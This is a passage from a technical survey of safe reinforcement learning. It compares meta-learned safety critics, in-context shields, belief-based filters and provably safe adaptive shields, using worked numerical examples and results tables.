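A simplified critic shows what meta-training can add to pooled training. Suppose an action has a risk of 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 in another, and the critic estimates this risk as $0.5 + kz$, where $k$ and $z$ are weights and $z$ starts at 0. The starting estimate of 0.5 is the best single estimate for the pooled data, whatever the value of $k$, but $k$ determines how quickly the estimate can change. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $z$ closes a fraction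 $\alpha k^2$ of the gap between the estimate and the true risk. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a step on data from the dangerous environment raises the estimate to 0.54 if $k = 1$ and to 0.9 if $k^2 = 10$. Pooled training does not favor the larger $k$, but the MAML objective does because it measures the loss after the step.

Luo and colleagues show the same effect with maps of estimated risk in a maze. After they moved the gaps in the walls, the meta-learned critic's map adjusted in far fewer gradient steps than the pooled critic's. Moving the gaps changes which states are unsafe, so retuning may also help when the hazards themselves move.

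The pooled critic nearly matched MESA in the navigation tests but had clearly more violations with the disabled legged robots. Luo and colleagues suggest that changes in the navigation dynamics had little effect on which behaviour was safe, particularly in Navigation 2, so one critic could work in every navigation environment. Losing a joint has a much larger effect on how a robot can move without falling, and a critic fitted to all the robots may not represent the boundary between safe and unsafe movement well for any of them.

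That explanation is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. Navigation had at least 20 training environments and the legged robots had only three or four, so the pooled critic for the legged robots had fewer examples of how dynamics can vary. The pooled critic also used a learning rate of 0.0003 during retuning, while MESA's critic used 0.001. Some of MESA's faster adaptation might come from this higher rate, which a test with matched learning rates could check.

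Pooling works better when the module's inputs identify the environment. Tabbara and colleagues found that, on familiar robots, filters trained on four robots had collisions in 39.8% of episodes, compared with 37.6% for filters trained only on the robot being tested, but the pooled filters let the robots complete more tasks. Their inputs describe each robot's links, so the same command on two robots produces different inputs. MESA's critic receives no information about which joint is dead, so its pooled data can contain identical inputs with different risks. Retuning resolves this conflict by changing the weights, whereas Li and colleagues keep the weights fixed and condition on recent experience.

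### Frozen, fine-tuned and newly trained versions

Luo and colleagues' results support meta-learning as preparation for retuning. The results don't show how much retuning itself reduces violations, because the researchers did not test a critic that stayed frozen in the new environment.

Mani and colleagues trained a network on Buttons to predict the number of steps to the next violation, then compared freezing and fine-tuning it when they transferred it to Goal. Fine-tuning closed the frozen network's gap in final results, and it let the agent meet its cost limit sooner than a network newly trained on Goal did.

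In another version, the task policy itself came from Buttons. Adding the frozen network made learning much faster than transferring the policy alone. Fine-tuning the network made learning faster still and kept costs within the limit more reliably.

The network did not need retuning when the cost limit changed. A network trained on Buttons with a limit of 10 and then frozen sped up learning on Goal under several other limits. Its predictions remained useful because it predicts the number of steps to the next violation, which does not depend on how many violations the designer permits.

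Freezing did much less harm here than on the racing car, probably because the robot's dynamics stayed the same and only the distribution of hazards changed. The network also gave the task policy predictions instead of overriding its actions, and a policy can learn to disregard a misleading prediction but not a filter that overrides it.

### Safety while the module is changing

A robot may have to keep moving while its module retunes. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studies this period for filters that assign each state a safety value and treat states with values of at least zero as safe. Weaker motors, stronger wind or a new obstacle can make it impossible for the robot to avoid a violation from some of those states. The filter continues to label them safe until its values change.

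The basic algorithm from Tonkens and colleagues recalculates the values repeatedly and, if it converges, reaches a safe set for the new conditions, but it guarantees nothing before then. A more cautious version first only lowers values, shrinking the supposedly safe set until no wrongly included states remain, and then lets the set expand again. They prove that the number of states wrongly labelled safe never rises along the way, provided the environment does not change again. Even so, the robot may already be in a state that has just become dangerous.

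They also argue that stronger motors can only make an existing filter safer. This is consistent with the racing car's failures on grippier surfaces, because more grip changes what the same steering command does, while a stronger motor leaves the old commands available with the same effects.

MESA has no equivalent of the shrinking stage. A gradient step that corrects one risk estimate can lower another that was right, and only the pessimistic start provides a margin for such errors. However, MESA does not need a model of the new dynamics. The method of Tonkens and colleagues needs both a model and a grid of states, which limits methods of this kind to systems with few state variables.

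### When retuning is worth its violations

A safety critic's training data include violations that some robot had to commit. In the Ant test, the three training datasets together contain about 339,000 unsafe steps, though many may belong to the same fall because recording continued after a violation. Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments, but their experiments used data from simulated agents that were allowed to fail. Real logs would probably contain fewer accidents and often end at the first one.

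Ni and Kamgarpour likewise allow violations in a simulator during training and forbid them in the real world. MESA's first phase can follow the same rule, but its second phase cannot, because its data must come from the new environment. For HalfCheetah, the data came from a policy with random weights. If violations were as frequent in the quarter-sized dataset as in the full one, it would still contain about 600 unsafe steps.

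These violations belong in the comparison with a frozen module. If the tuning data contain $D$ violations, the retuned module allows $V_r$ more during learning and a frozen module would allow $V_f$, then retuning reduces the total only when

$$D + V_r < V_f.$$

In Navigation 1, for example, retuning would have to prevent more than 15 later violations to make up for those in its data. The published results do not include $V_f$ for any of the five tests, so they do not show whether retuning prevented enough violations.

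When the dynamics stay the same and the sensors register hazards in the same way, freezing is the better default, as IR²L's results on Buttons and Push suggest. Fine-tuning may still improve performance if the hazards are distributed differently. Retuning makes the most sense when a change in the body or the surface alters which actions are safe and the robot can survive the mistakes that reveal the change. A small legged robot on a padded floor meets both conditions. A car on an icy mountain road meets only the first, so it needs a filter that can handle ice without learning from a crash.

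## Fixed filters that infer the new task from recent experience

A driver can tell that a road is icy without crashing, because braking lightly slows the car less than usual. A safety filter can use the same kind of evidence if it receives recent states, actions and costs as well as the current state. Its weights stay frozen on the new task, but its estimate of an action's risk changes as evidence arrives. Unlike MESA's critic, such a filter needs no batch of data from the new environment, so it can start at once and adjust at every step. However, it learned to interpret that history from its training tasks, so it may misjudge risk when the new task is unlike any of them.

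### A task policy that adapts through its context

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind, the Q-Barrier shield, in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It protects a task policy called SCARED, whose weights are also frozen. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained SCARED on many tasks in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. On a new task, SCARED receives a growing record of its own states, actions, rewards and costs, called the *context*. If the agent steps on a hidden obstacle, the cost enters the context, and in the next episode the same weights can produce a route around that spot.

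SCARED's training maximises the total return over a series of episodes and penalises episodes that exceed a cost budget. The policy also takes the budget as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. But the budget affects behaviour only through what the network has learned. On an unfamiliar task, the policy may favour an action that is likely to exceed the budget, and the shield adds an explicit check for this.

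Neither this shield nor the policy has its weights updated on the new task, so no such update can damage the shield. The tests therefore don't show whether the shield could protect a policy during gradient updates, as IR²L's instinct network did. The shield and the policy also train together and share the network that processes the context, so a designer couldn't simply attach the shield to another policy.

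### The margin and the weights

At step $t$, the shared network condenses the context and the current state into a vector $z_t$. Four safety critics then estimate the total cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent takes action $a$. The shield subtracts the highest of these estimates, $Q^+(z_t, a)$, from the remaining budget $B_t$, which is the episode's budget minus the cost so far:

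$$m_t(a) = B_t - Q^+(z_t, a).$$

A negative margin $m_t(a)$ means that at least one critic expects the action to lead to overspending. The shield gives each candidate action the weight

$$w_t(a) = \pi(a)\, e^{-\max\{0,\; -m_t(a)\}},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability for it. Dividing each weight by their total gives the final probabilities. When actions are continuous, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy and leaves out $\pi(a)$, because likely actions already appear more often among the draws.

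Suppose the agent has used 3 of its budget of 5, leaving 2. It can go straight across a group of obstacles, along their edge or around them.

| Action | Policy's probability | Highest predicted cost | Margin | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0.5 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Along the edge | 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.182 | 0.45 |
| Around | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.49 |

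The probability of the policy's most likely action drops from 50% to 6%. For the edge route, suppose the other three critics predict costs of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8. The average of all four estimates is 1.7, which would fit the budget, but the shield uses the highest estimate to guard against underestimating the cost.

In the first episode, before the agent had encountered any of these obstacles, the critics might have predicted a cost of only 1.5 for going straight across, and the action would have kept its full weight. The position, remaining budget and network weights could be the same in both cases, and only the recorded costs would account for the difference.

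This rule discourages actions but never forbids them. An agent that faced the choice above 16 times would go straight across about once. If every candidate has a negative margin, the budget lowers all the weights by the same factor, so its size no longer matters. Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard version that deletes candidates with negative margins, much as SQRL masks risky actions. The two versions performed similarly in most tests. The researchers chose the soft version because, with it, a small error near a margin of zero doesn't abruptly change which actions are available.

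The rule they ran is more lenient than the formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the test, before comparing it with the predicted cost. With a factor of 1.25, the 2 units in the example count as 2.5, so the edge route has a margin of zero and is not penalized. Its final probability rises to 0.55.

### A bound that covers one step

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the margin can shrink in one step. Let $\bar m_t$ be the largest margin among the candidates at step $t$. After the agent takes action $a_t$,

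$$\bar m_{t+1} \;\ge\; m_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon.$$

The term $\Delta_t$ measures how far the critics' estimate fell below the minimum consistent with what followed, which is the cost of the step plus the lowest estimate at the predicted next state. The term $L\varepsilon$ allows for errors in that prediction, which comes from a learned model of how $z_t$ changes. The factor $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and $L$ is the most that the critics' estimates can change per unit of distance.

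Suppose the agent takes the route around the obstacles, with a predicted cost of 1.2 and a margin of 0.8. The step costs 1 and the lowest estimate at the predicted next state is 0.5, so the original estimate should have been at least 1.5, and $\Delta_t$ is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. If $L\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the best margin at the next step is at least 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4.

This doesn't guarantee that the whole episode stays within budget. A positive $\bar m_{t+1}$ means only that some candidate appears to fit within the budget, and the soft rule may pick another. Kwon and colleagues therefore derive a bound for the whole episode with a third term, the *selection gap*, which is the difference between the predicted cost of the chosen action and the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. If some candidate at the first step appears to fit within the budget, the episode's cost can exceed its budget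 by at most the sum of all three terms over all steps. If the three terms together average 0.05 per step, a 200-step episode can exceed its budget by as much as 10, which is large compared with the budgets of 0 to 5 in the shield's 200-step tests.

The errors on a new task are also unknown in advance. Kwon and colleagues checked afterwards how often the critics' estimates were high enough, using a discounted version of the condition behind $\Delta_t$. The estimates met this condition on about 90% of steps in three of the five tests, but on only 72% and 71% in the other two.

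### Results on five tests

The tests come from Moeini and colleagues. In DarkRoom, an agent crosses a grid and perceives only its own position, so it must discover the goal and the obstacles by reaching them. Point and Car involve the same problem, but with simulated robots that have no range-finders. Most goals and obstacles are near the centre in the training layouts and near the edges in the test layouts. The HalfCheetah and Ant robots incur costs when they exceed a hidden speed limit, which varies between tasks but comes from the same range in training and testing.

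The table compares the shielded agent with unshielded SCARED, with results averaged over the budgets in each range. The last column gives the share of executed actions that had a negative margin under the more lenient rule.

| Test | Budgets per episode | Change in return | Change in cost | Executed with negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1–15 | +54.4% | −44.1% | 1.6% |
| Point | 10–50 | +36.3% | −2.1% | 1.3% |
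| Car | 10–50 | +10.1% | −1.0% | 2.0% |
| Ant | 0–5 | +31.0% | −74.2% | 4.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 0–5 | −39.1% | −81.3% | 25.8% |

In Point and Car, the shielded agent at first incurred higher costs than SCARED. Its costs were 25% lower from the third episode onward in Point and 20% lower from the second onward in Car. The higher early costs offset most of these later reductions, so the overall reductions were small. A filter that relies on experience offers the least protection at the start of a task, when the policy also has the least experience of it.

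The shield's checks cannot explain all of these gains. In Point, while some budget remained, 99.9% of single actions drawn from the policy already passed the check. The shield therefore needed to intervene less than once in ten episodes, far too rarely to raise the return by 36%. The rest of the gains probably come from training, in which the shielded agent's network, unlike SCARED's, also learned to predict how its vector $z_t$ would change.

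Kwon and colleagues separated these two effects only in DarkRoom:

| Agent in DarkRoom | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Shield without the extra prediction training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Extra prediction training without the shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Both | 0.898 | 0.920 |

With the extra training, adding the shield cut the cost by 54%. Without that training, the shielded agent had a slightly higher cost than SCARED. The shield evidently needs a good summary of the context to predict costs correctly. Checking predicted cost against the remaining budget also helped. Under the same basic training, the shield's rule achieved a return of 0.769, while a simpler rule that penalised predicted cost regardless of the budget achieved 0.633 at a slightly higher cost.

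The comparison included two gradient-based methods, Xu and Zhu's and a version of MAML with a penalty for costs. They either failed to reduce costs consistently or gave up much of the return. In HalfCheetah, Xu and Zhu's method earned more than the shielded agent, but its average cost was about 6 against a budget of 1. Moeini and colleagues found that neither method changed its behaviour much when the budget changed. Li and colleagues also struggled to get good results from methods of this type, so the comparison may partly reflect how much practice and tuning these methods need.

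### Excessive caution, small budgets and long runs

In HalfCheetah's main test, the average cost fell 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, and the return fell 39%, from 253 to 154. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors in predicting $z_t$ made the shield too cautious, because these errors were largest in HalfCheetah. This explanation is doubtful because the shield doesn't use the prediction model when it chooses actions, and the errors altered the critics' estimates less in HalfCheetah than in any other test.

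A more direct explanation is that the critics probably overestimated future costs and pushed the agent away from faster movements that would have stayed within budget. The agent's average cost was 0.35, far below the average budget of 2.5. Yet on about a fifth of HalfCheetah decisions, none of the eight candidates passed the check even though some budget remained, and doubling the number of candidates made no difference.

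The shielded agent's average cost exceeded its budget only when that budget was close to zero. At that level, even a small misjudgement can put the agent over budget. Often no candidate has a positive margin either, so the shield can only favour those with the lowest cost. This is a serious limitation because a safety rule that must hold at every step amounts to a budget of zero. The shield is better suited to limiting costs that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear or energy use, than to preventing collisions with people.

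Long runs caused a different failure. Kwon and colleagues trained the Point and Car agents on contexts covering about 20 episodes, then ran them for 100. Between episodes 20 and 100, Point's average cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5 and its return fell by almost half. Car's return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. The agents received only the most recent 1,500 steps, so their input was never longer than in training. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting, but it doesn't keep behaviour stable when the context contains unfamiliar experience.

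Average costs can also hide how often an agent breaks its budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with earlier evaluations, including the Q-Barrier shield's, in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a simpler rule that makes actions with a high predicted immediate cost less likely. Its penalty rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. In HalfCheetah, the agent with this rule had a lower average cost than a separately trained agent without it, but it broke its budget in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3%. In Ant, it broke the budget about half as often but by about twice as much each time. The published Q-Barrier results don't include these measures.

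### One state, two beliefs

The Q-Barrier shield does not explicitly estimate which task the agent faces. Li and colleagues use a safety value that depends on both the physical state and a *belief*, an estimate that assigns a probability to each possible task. This safety value is the highest achievable probability of never entering an unsafe state.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a no-go zone, cannot brake, and can avoid the zone only by turning left. In one task the steering works normally. In the other the wires are swapped, so the cart turns the opposite way from the command. Let $p$ be the probability that the steering is normal. Just before the zone, commanding left is safe with probability $p$ and commanding right is safe with probability $1 - p$. The safety value is the larger of these two probabilities.

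If $p$ is 0.98, the value is 0.98, and a filter that requires 0.95 can treat the state as safe. If $p$ is 0.5, the value is only 0.5, even though the cart has the same position and speed. The state would be perfectly safe in either task if the agent knew which one it faced, so the danger comes from not knowing which command to give.

One step earlier, the cart still has room for a small swerve to either side. If it goes straight, it learns nothing and arrives at the zone with a safety value of 0.5. If it commands left, the direction of the swerve shows how the steering works, and the cart can then avoid the zone with certainty, so commanding left has a safety value of 1. A filter that considers future beliefs would block the straight move and let the cart test its steering while a mistake is still harmless.

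Li and colleagues compute such values with a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For physical state $x$, belief $b$ and action $a$,

$$Q(x, b, a) = g(x) \sum_o P(o \mid x, b, a)\, V(x', b'), \qquad V(x, b) = \max_a Q(x, b, a).$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it is not. The sum covers everything the agent might observe next, including the next state $x'$ and the reward. Bayes' rule gives the new belief by multiplying each task's probability by how likely that task made the observation $o$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1:

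$$b'(k) = \frac{P_k(o \mid x, a)\, b(k)}{\sum_j P_j(o \mid x, a)\, b(j)},$$

where $k$ and $j$ stand for possible tasks. In the cart example, commanding left one step before the last chance gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

A network can't reliably learn the right values from this equation alone, because an estimate of zero everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version with a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

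$$Q_\gamma(x, b, a) = g(x)\Big[(1 - \gamma) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid x, b, a)\, V_\gamma(x', b')\Big].$$

They prove that this version has exactly one solution, which is the highest probability of avoiding a violation until the run ends, if the run had a $1 - \gamma$ chance of ending after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that makes a violation certain in 10 steps has a value of about 0.10, and one that makes it certain in 300 steps has a value of about 0.95. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

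### From exact beliefs to a learned filter

Exact beliefs usually take too much computation, so Li and colleagues train a network to turn the context into a normal distribution over possible task descriptions. The agent samples one description from this distribution at each step. Two safety critics estimate the discounted value of the proposed action under that description, and the filter uses the lower estimate. If that estimate is below a threshold slightly less than 1, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

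This shortcut loses some of the theory's benefits. The critics receive a single description with no direct measure of its uncertainty. In the cart example, a sampled description that indicates normal steering could make commanding left look safe even when the evidence is evenly split. The training target also uses the same description for the current step and the next, so it doesn't directly reward an early test that would resolve the uncertainty.

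Li and colleagues tested the method on two versions of HalfCheetah with three random seeds each. In one, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. The other was the target-speed test, with a limit of 1.5, 100 target speeds for training and 30 for testing. The method kept violations close to zero in both versions and earned competitive returns. When the target speed was below the limit, it did about as well as a meta-learning method with no safety mechanism. When the target was above the limit, it gave up reward to stay within the limit.

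These results show that a learned filter can enforce a limit at nearly every step while the agent adapts. But they don't test safety that depends on the agent's belief about the task, because the speed limit and the robot's dynamics were the same in every task within each version. The agent needed its belief to find out which speed or direction would earn reward, but a filter could have used the physical state alone to determine which speeds were safe.

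### When the inference is wrong

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) test this more directly in *Deception Game*. A simulated car approaches someone crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian moves at up to 2 metres per second along the crossing and the rider at up to 8, so the car needs more room if the person might be a rider. The belief-based controller guards against each type only while it assigns that type a probability of at least 0.2, and it plans for how that probability may change. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the person always behaved like a type the controller was guarding against, and another 1,000 in which the person could behave like a type the controller had assigned a probability as low as 0.05.

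| Controller | Average time to finish | Failures, behaviour as assumed | Failures, unexpected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the more likely type | 4.5 s | 11% | 16.4% |
| Always guards against both types | 6.3 s | 0% | 0% |
| Uses the changing belief | 4.7 s | 0% | 3.3% |

The times are for the first condition. Using the belief cut the time by about a quarter with no loss of safety, as long as the person's behaviour fitted the assumption. When it did not, only the controller that always guarded against both types had no failures.

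A larger simulation made the filter's task harder by adding nine possible destinations and training the person's movements to cause failures. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) compared two learned filters over 1,000 trials. The belief-based filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of trials and let it finish in time in 99.8%. With a filter that used only the physical state, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and finished in time in 37.6%. Using beliefs improved both safety and performance in this simulation, probably because the second filter always had to guard against every possible movement, and its learned approximation of that harder problem was poor.

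The remaining failures came mostly from wrong inferences. In 475 of a further 20,000 trials, the person moved in a way the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those trials (71%) ended unsafely. When the inference held, only about 0.5% of trials were unsafe. The person's trained movements had exploited this weakness by keeping the car's belief about the person's type close to an even split, so the car took longer to recognize the type. A filter can allow for such errors by adding a safety margin based on how wrong its recent predictions have been. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this with statistically calibrated bounds on a model that infers the dynamics from recent steps.

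## Shields with guarantees that loosen as unknowns are measured

Hu's filter failed mostly when it had wrongly ruled out a movement. A shield can lower this risk by starting with bounds wide enough to contain the true values and narrowing them only as far as its measurements justify. It is then most cautious at the start of an unfamiliar task and permits more as it collects more measurements.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for building shields that loosen as unknowns are measured. Its model of the environment contains unknown quantities, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' original shield depends on one fixed model. The shield's rule is a formula that takes bounds on the unknown quantities as inputs. An expert proves once that the formula is safe for any true bounds, so a tighter bound needs no new proof.

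### A train with unfamiliar brakes

A train at position $x$ with speed $v$ must stop by point $e$. Every $T$ seconds, its controller chooses a command $u$ between $-B$, full braking, and $A$, full acceleration. The train's acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where the *response* $\theta$ is how strongly the train reacts to commands and the *disturbance* $\varphi$ is a constant extra push. Both are unknown, but the shield has the bounds $\underline\theta \le \theta \le \bar\theta$ and $\varphi \le \bar\varphi$.

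Before it accepts a command to accelerate, the shield checks that the train could still stop in time if everything went as badly as the bounds allow. The train might accelerate at up to $a^+ = \bar\theta u + \bar\varphi$ for $T$ seconds. After that, full braking would slow it at a rate of at least $b = \underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$. A train with speed $w$ that brakes at rate $b$ needs a distance of $w^2/2b$ to stop, so the *acceleration guard* is

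$$x + vT + \tfrac12 a^+ T^2 + \frac{(v + a^+ T)^2}{2b} \le e.$$

If a command fails this test, the shield can replace it with full braking.

Suppose the speed is 10, the time step is 1, the command is 1 and the maximum braking command is 2. The table shows the guard's calculation with loose and tight bounds.

| | Loose bounds | Tight bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
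| Largest disturbance | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Highest possible acceleration | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Distance covered during the step | 10.7 | 10.55 |
| Speed after the step | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Guaranteed braking rate | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Distance needed to brake | 65.0 | 33.3 |
| Total distance required | 75.7 | 43.9 |

The shield forbids this acceleration within about 75.7 units of the stopping point under loose bounds, and within about 43.9 under tight ones. Most of the reduction comes from knowing the brakes better, since raising the lower bound on the response from 0.6 to 0.95 would by itself cut the distance to 48.9. If the response were known to be exactly 1 and the disturbance exactly 0, the distance would be 40.75, only about 3 units less than with the tight bounds.

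### New knowledge can only add permission

The safety proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. For the train, the invariant is that full braking would still stop it in time:

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e, \qquad b > 0.$$

At a speed of 10, the invariant requires the train to be at least 50 units from the stopping point under the loose bounds and 27 units under the tight bounds. A train 45 units away therefore satisfies the invariant only under the tight bounds. If a later measurement could bring back the loose bounds, the proof would no longer guarantee that this train can stop safely.

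Feng and colleagues rule this out by requiring that new knowledge never makes a safe state unsafe. The expert must prove that tighter bounds can only make the invariant easier to satisfy, and the shield replaces a bound only when the new value is tighter.

The expert must also prove that permitted actions preserve the invariant, that the invariant implies safety, that at least one action always passes the guard, and that each way of calculating a bound is valid. The four case studies required proofs of 32 formulas. A theorem prover proved 27 with little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

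Because the shield never widens a bound, its guarantee holds only if the unknowns stay constant. Suppose rain lowers the response to 0.8 after the shield has settled on the tight bounds, and the disturbance is 0.05. A train that accelerates 43.9 units away, the shortest distance at which the guard allows it, now needs about 48.4 units to complete the step and stop. It overshoots by about 4.5 units, although the guard allowed every action.

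### A budget for statistical mistakes

The shield tightens its bounds with noisy measurements of the train's acceleration. If the commands $u_i$ and $u_j$ produce the readings $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$, the disturbance cancels when the shield subtracts one reading from the other:

$$\frac{\omega_j - \omega_i}{u_j - u_i} = \theta - \frac{\eta_j - \eta_i}{u_j - u_i},$$

where $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$ are the measurement errors. Suppose the commands are −1 and 1 and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. One pair of readings then gives an estimate of the response with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A bound that is wrong with a probability of only one in ten million must lie 5.2 standard deviations away, or 0.37. Averaging about 54 separate pairs shrinks this margin to 0.05, which matches the tight bounds in the example. If the bound could be wrong with a probability of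 one in a thousand, about 19 pairs would be enough.

No finite number of readings makes the bound certain, so each update carries a small probability of error, $\varepsilon$. The shield subtracts $\varepsilon$ from a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds the remaining budget, the shield skips the update and keeps its current bounds.

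By the main theorem, a run with a safety budget of $\varepsilon$ stays safe at every step with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The logical proof guarantees safety if all the bounds are true, and the probability that any of them is false is at most the total budget the updates use. A step uses some of the budget only when the shield tightens a bound, so the guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer. In the Q-Barrier shield's bound, by contrast, error terms add up at every step.

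A learned *inference policy* decides when to use the budget and how to combine the readings, but it must do so without access to the readings' values. Otherwise it could select whichever readings gave the most permissive bound. If each of 20 independent bounds has a 1% chance of being wrong, the most permissive one has as much as an 18% chance of being wrong. For a similar reason, the shield cannot use the same reading at two control steps. Learning can therefore affect how quickly the shield loosens but cannot invalidate its guarantee.

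In meta-training, each episode may have a different track, so the bounds reset and the shield gets a new budget. The probability of a failure over all of training is then at most the budget per episode multiplied by the number of episodes. In one of the case studies, training lasted 400,000 steps, with at most 40 steps per episode, so there were at least 10,000 episodes. With a budget of one in ten million per episode, the bound for all of training is at least 0.001. With a budget of 0.001 per episode, it would be at least 10, and the theorem would give no guarantee for training as a whole.

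### Two trains, a bridge and an approaching aircraft

Feng and colleagues compared their adaptive shield with an unshielded agent and with a shield that kept its initial bounds. All three agents had the same kind of information about the unknowns. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Test | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, no shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
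|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth with noisy sensors | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. In the hill test, measuring the unknowns recovered a little over half of the return lost with the fixed shield. In the aircraft test, it recovered about 95%.

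The trains ran on tracks whose slope was unknown and varied from place to place. A slope reading is less reliable farther from where it was taken, so the shield adds an allowance that grows with distance. On the irregular tracks, a reading from 100 metres back needed an allowance of 0.2 metres per second squared. On the smooth tracks it needed only 0.001, but the sensor was a thousand times noisier. Using all new readings at every step therefore worked well on the irregular tracks, with a return of 9.6, and poorly on the smooth ones, with 6.4. Waiting 20 steps to combine more readings gave 8.5 on the irregular tracks and 8.7 on the smooth ones. The learned inference policy reached 9.1 on both, slightly worse than the best fixed schedule on the irregular tracks, but it didn't need a designer to choose the schedule.

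The bridge test shows why a shield may need to reward exploration indirectly. A robot had to cross a river at night without knowing where the bridge was, and the fixed shield never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. It learned this search without being programmed to do it, because better information led the shield to permit the crossing.

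In the aircraft test, a collision-avoidance system had to work out whether an approaching aircraft was following the same avoidance rules. If it was, a gentler manoeuvre would do. Two signals, one from radio calls and one from the aircraft's path, each had a one in ten thousand chance of wrongly indicating that it was. One signal was therefore too unreliable for the risk budget of one in ten million per episode, but two independent signals would both be wrong only once in a hundred million cases. If the two signals always failed together instead, the risk would be a thousand times the budget.

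Larger budgets did cause crashes. On the smooth tracks, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to an average of 124 crashes in training, and a budget of 0.001 led to one crash across the three runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows up to 400 expected crashes in 4,000 episodes at a budget of 0.1.

The zero-crash results support the design, but the simulators were built to satisfy the shield's assumptions. For a real train, the designer would have to know the form of the equations, valid initial bounds and the distribution of the sensor noise. Suppose the accelerometer always reads 0.1 too low. The error cancels when the shield subtracts two readings, so its bounds on the response remain valid. But the shield estimates the disturbance from single readings, so that estimate is also 0.1 too low, and more data would only tighten the bound around the wrong value. The safety budget covers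 only random error, so it doesn't protect against this constant bias.

### Hidden dynamics and a margin from past errors

Writing down how an unknown enters the equations is feasible for a train but much harder for a robot with many joints. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, replace the equations with a learned model that adjusts to hidden parameters such as damping or density. The model is a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural networks:

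$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The networks $g_i$ learn beforehand from recorded episodes with varied dynamics and then stay frozen. On a new task, only the coefficients $b_i$ change. The shield quickly recalculates them with a least-squares fit to recent steps. The task policy also receives the coefficients as a description of the current dynamics.

Suppose a single function, the commanded move, is enough to predict the displacement of the robot whose new wheels carry it 50% farther than commanded. If a command of 0.02 moves the robot by 0.03, the function's coefficient is 1.5. The shield can then predict that a command of 0.03, which the frozen module allowed, would take the robot into the no-go zone 0.03 units away.

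The prediction may still be slightly wrong, so the shield uses *conformal prediction* to add a margin based on the size of past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the margin $\Gamma$ is the 98th smallest error. If the order of the errors carries no information, the next error has at least a 98% chance of being within $\Gamma$. The shield allows for an error of $\Gamma$ in the robot's predicted position and another in the obstacle's, so an action passes only if the predicted gap exceeds the required distance by more than $2\Gamma$. With $\Gamma = 0.002$, the largest command for the robot with the new wheels is just over 0.017.

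When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, scores each by its predicted gap minus the margin, and picks at random among the highest-scoring safe ones. If none are safe, it takes the highest-scoring one. Away from obstacles, the policy acts without this check. In the tests, the full check ran on between 6% and 23% of steps, and episodes took at most about 14% longer.

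Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1 - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no safe action is available under the shield's margin. If $\delta$ is 0.02 and no action qualifies on 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. Even when a safe action always exists, it allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. This suits a robot that can brush against obstacles, but it is far weaker than a guarantee for a whole run.

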